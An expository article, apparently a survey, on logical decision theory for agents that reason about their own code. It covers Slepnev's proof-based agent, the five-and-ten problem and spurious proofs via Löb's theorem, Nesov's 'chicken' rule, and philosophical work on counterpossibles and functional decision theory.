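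However, the argument guarantees only the payoff of the action that the agent takes. Another reader showed why this matters if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. The agent's probability function assigns 99 percent to "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and 99 percent to "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't return 1. So a designer can't find a good probability function just by penalising confidence in falsehoods.

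The construction also assumes that world() responds only to what agent() returns. If world() could inspect the agent's code or count its steps, it could single out any given agent for punishment. Yudkowsky excluded the Alphabetical Box because of the same difficulty. The method also doesn't work for predicting other agents. Two exact copies will cooperate in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, because world() calls the same program for both moves. But Slepnev thought the argument failed if the payoffs differed slightly between the players. To predict the other player's move, an agent would have to prove that the other won't find some theorem with a higher payoff, which again requires a proof of consistency.

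### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's agent compares all the theorems up to a fixed length, so the designer has to choose a length that allows for the useful proofs in a world nobody has seen yet. An agent that instead stops as soon as it has a proof about each action can fail at a trivially easy choice. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that misleading proofs were a problem, according to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012).

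Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and gets whatever it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although you would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

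Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its supposition is false.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's formal system can prove this by going through the steps above.
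5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every statement in the proof is true. Because the agent never takes the $10 bill, it never gets evidence against its low estimate of what taking the bill would yield, and more thinking wouldn't correct that estimate.

Slepnev's original agent would get this right. It would list "if I take the $10, I get $10", which has a very short proof, and no sound system could prove a higher payoff for the $5. The earlier argument rules out theorems that make an action look good enough to take when it isn't, but not theorems that make a good action look bad. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds can reject a good action because of one of those.

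An agent that tries shorter proofs first will also take the $10 here, but only because the example is so simple. Slepnev imagines adding a long calculation to the part of world() that pays $10. A genuine proof of what the $10 action pays has to go through the calculation, while the misleading proof can ignore it and stays about as short as before. A designer could therefore create the problem by accident, by having the agent look first at actions likely to have short proofs. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of zero, taking the $5 would be correct, but the agent would still choose it because of the misleading proof.

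Slepnev also describes an agent that receives a proof from someone else, checks it and acts on it if it is valid. This check doesn't protect the agent, because a malicious supplier can find a valid proof that leads it to take $5 instead of $10.

### Acting against proofs about oneself

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent that can ask an oracle whether any given statement has a proof. No real computer could provide such an oracle, but with one the agent needs no limit on proof length. For each action, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from the action.

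Knowing its own search order harms this agent. Suppose the first payoff it tries to prove is $5 for taking the $5 bill and $0 for taking the $10 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could prove any payoff for taking it, so it would record $0 and take the $5. A proof that it won't take the $10 would therefore make that statement true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

Vladimir Nesov's repair adds a first step, in which the agent checks, for each action, whether its system proves that it won't take that action. If so, the agent takes the action immediately, a rule known as "playing chicken with the universe". If the system is sound, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make its conclusion false. So the agent never acts on this rule, but having it prevents the proofs that cause the trouble. Each action then has at most one provable payoff, since proofs of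 two different payoffs would together prove that the agent won't take the action. In the five-and-ten problem those payoffs are $5 and $10, and the agent takes the $10.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this kind, the only search order that guarantees the best outcome has the same effect. The agent must check whether it can prove that any action yields the highest possible payoff before it considers lower payoffs. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 yields the highest payoff, so it would take the $10. The first proof would then have a false conclusion, which is impossible in a sound system.

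Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use an agent that searches through outcomes from best to worst. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, with possible payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent first looks for an action that provably yields 3. It finds none, because getting 3 would require it to defect while its copy cooperated. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

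Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the repair, because it works by keeping the agent ignorant of itself. It is also unclear whether the repaired agent is reflectively consistent, meaning that it would keep the extra step if it could edit its own code. An agent that trusted its formal system could see that the step will never lead to an action and might delete it as a waste of time, which could bring back the five-and-ten problem.

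The repair doesn't carry over easily to probabilities either. The obvious version has the agent take any action it assigns a probability of zero. But in the system Christiano and his colleagues designed for beliefs about one's own beliefs, this rule may only raise the probability to something infinitely small.

An agent that is safe when reasoning about itself can still be wrong about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein use their procedure to find the best action for a program that always outputs "Low". The possible outputs, High, Medium and Low, would yield payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that this program never outputs Medium, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

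### A misleading conditional that survives the repair

Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length might distinguish an action's real consequences from misleading ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that doing so yields 10.

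The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, even though action 1 would seem to pay 10, since mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If the agent took action 1, it would have found a proof that taking action 1 implies consistency. Peano arithmetic could also prove that the agent takes action 1, by following the agent's search. Together these would prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. So Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is zero.

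Nesov's extra step doesn't change this result. Peano arithmetic never proves that the agent won't take action 1, so the agent has no such proof to act against. The counterexample's author argues that we should trust the intuition that action 1 wouldn't really have yielded zero.

Another response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves, and it offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. An agent that reasoned in one of these couldn't complete the fifth step of the five-and-ten argument. But it could still learn without Löb's theorem that it won't take the $10, and ordinary logic would then let it derive any conclusion from the supposition that it does.

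### Uncertainty and experiment

Demski and Garrabrant explain why the problem remains even though real agents are never completely certain what they will do, if only because hardware fails. Suppose an agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would probably make it do other harmful things too, so the agent expects turning right to go badly and keeps turning left. Soares and Fallenstein make the same complaint about evidential decision theory (EDT). If an EDT agent expects to take the best action only after a cosmic ray hits it, then when it supposes that it takes that action, it also supposes that it should pay to have itself reset.

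A better remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at random times it can't predict. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would sooner or later take the $10 bill and find out what it is worth. But it learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may hire it, either not foreseeing a random theft or excusing it as a one-off, and the agent then learns that stealing is profitable. If it made stealing its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

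People have no trouble taking the $10. If you imagine taking the $5, you might think "I'd have to be blind", but despite this strange prediction you still conclude that the $10 is better. A formal agent can make an equally strange prediction about the $10 and have no way to find out that it is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making includes something we don't yet understand.

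### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Part of the trouble comes from using the "if" of formal logic to express what would happen. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, use two examples about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. The standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis make every counterpossible true, including the second example. Timothy Williamson defends this result.

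An algorithm-output agent can't accept that all counterpossibles (conditionals with impossible antecedents) are true, because every action would then lead to every payoff. Soares and Fallenstein think some counterpossibles make good sense. For example, we can work out that much of the internet's encryption would fail if P equalled NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That conditional would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP are different. Soares and Fallenstein call counterpossibles about an algorithm's output logical counterfactuals, and say that a theory of good decisions needs them. But they aren't sure that a satisfactory general method for evaluating them exists.

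Schwarz has three worries about building a decision theory on them. The first is about how mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if functional decision theory (FDT) recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

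Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities would remain coherent. If the agent supposes a different output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, it is certain of axioms that imply the supposition is false. Ordinary probabilities don't allow this, since anything that follows from a certainty must be certain too. It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. If supposing a different output for one problem also changes the outputs for other problems, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

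### The kind of agent who chooses A

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why FDT needs the impossible supposition. He suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in the present problem. Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition is not impossible.

Kocurek develops a similar idea. He writes FDT's formula in the same style as the one for causal decision theory (CDT), with δ for the function that represents the agent's decision algorithm:

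FDT(a) = Σ P(δ ranks a highest □→ s) · V(a, s)

If δ stands for one particular function, we are still supposing something impossible. But "the agent's algorithm" can also mean whichever algorithm the agent uses. If ticket 7 wins a lottery, the winning number could still have been even, because another ticket might have won, although 7 itself couldn't have been even. In the same way, the agent's algorithm could have ranked one-boxing highest, because the agent could have used a different algorithm.

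Kocurek argues that, on this second reading, FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion case and staying in Damascus. This reading also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decision-making.

None of those three cases involves a twin, though, and the change could be a problem for FDT in cases that do. If you had used a different algorithm, your twin in the next room would presumably still have used the old one. You would then reason like Salamon's innards agent and defect against a copy that can't examine you. You could avoid this by supposing that whatever gave you both your algorithm had been different, but then you would have to decide how far back to imagine the change. Schwarz might welcome the defection, because he objects that FDT's supposition changes what every other user of the theory does,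 but for FDT's defenders, cooperating with a copy is one of the theory's main attractions.

Kocurek's second reading also depends on the agent not being certain that it would still be using the same function if its algorithm had ranked another act highest. If the agent is certain of this, the two readings coincide and it must again suppose something impossible. Kocurek calls the assumption that the agent is certain Counterfactual Robustness. It might hold for someone after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or for a decision theorist with complete faith in a theory. It is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its source code and reason from it, as Slepnev's agent does. FDT's inventors had this kind of agent in mind.

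### Proposals for evaluating the impossible

Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for agents of that kind, and he describes several existing approaches. One is to add impossible worlds to the possible ones and find which are most similar to ours. Another is to add mathematical facts to causal diagrams, as Yudkowsky did with the answer that two calculators share. Kocurek and the philosopher Ethan Jerzak instead treat an impossible supposition as a change in what our words mean, much as we can work out how many planets there would be if Pluto counted as one. To find out what would follow, the agent considers alternative interpretations that make the supposition true and checks whether the consequence is also true under them.

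Kocurek can use this to answer the worry about probabilities. When an agent supposes "A and not A", its "not" can have an unusual meaning, while the theorist describing the agent still uses "not" in the ordinary sense. The agent's probabilities then obey the usual rules as the theorist states them.

But an agent could interpret "my algorithm outputs one box" in a huge number of ways, and the opaque box will be full under some interpretations and empty under others. Kocurek admits that this problem remains, because which interpretations are reasonable depends on the context. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones bring the most utility in typical situations. That could work for common problems, but an agent that learned from its own choices would face the security guard's difficulty again.

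Huang and Wen's logic distinguishes types of impossible supposition. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, so it couldn't have had 50, but we can still reason normally about what would follow if it had, for instance that it would still be a metal. They therefore keep such cases in worlds that obey classical logic, and put outright contradictions in worlds where logic can fail. In a stronger version of the system, every supposition leads to at least one world, so no conditional is true merely because there are no worlds to check. They prove that both versions are sound, complete and decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine whether any formula is valid. These results show that non-trivial reasoning about the impossible can be orderly. However, the logic places few limits on which worlds an agent should consult when it supposes that it returns 2, so it doesn't determine that choice.

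Meulemans and colleagues avoid the question by including the connections between agents in the problem description. Classical game theory assumes that if one player changed policy, the others would keep theirs. In an "embedded equilibrium", as they define it, the problem explicitly states how the policies are related, and each player's policy must be the best response given that relation. Two players whose policies are the same function can then both cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and neither would do better by changing. The players have to agree on the relation beforehand, whereas Slepnev wanted the agent to discover it by reading the code.
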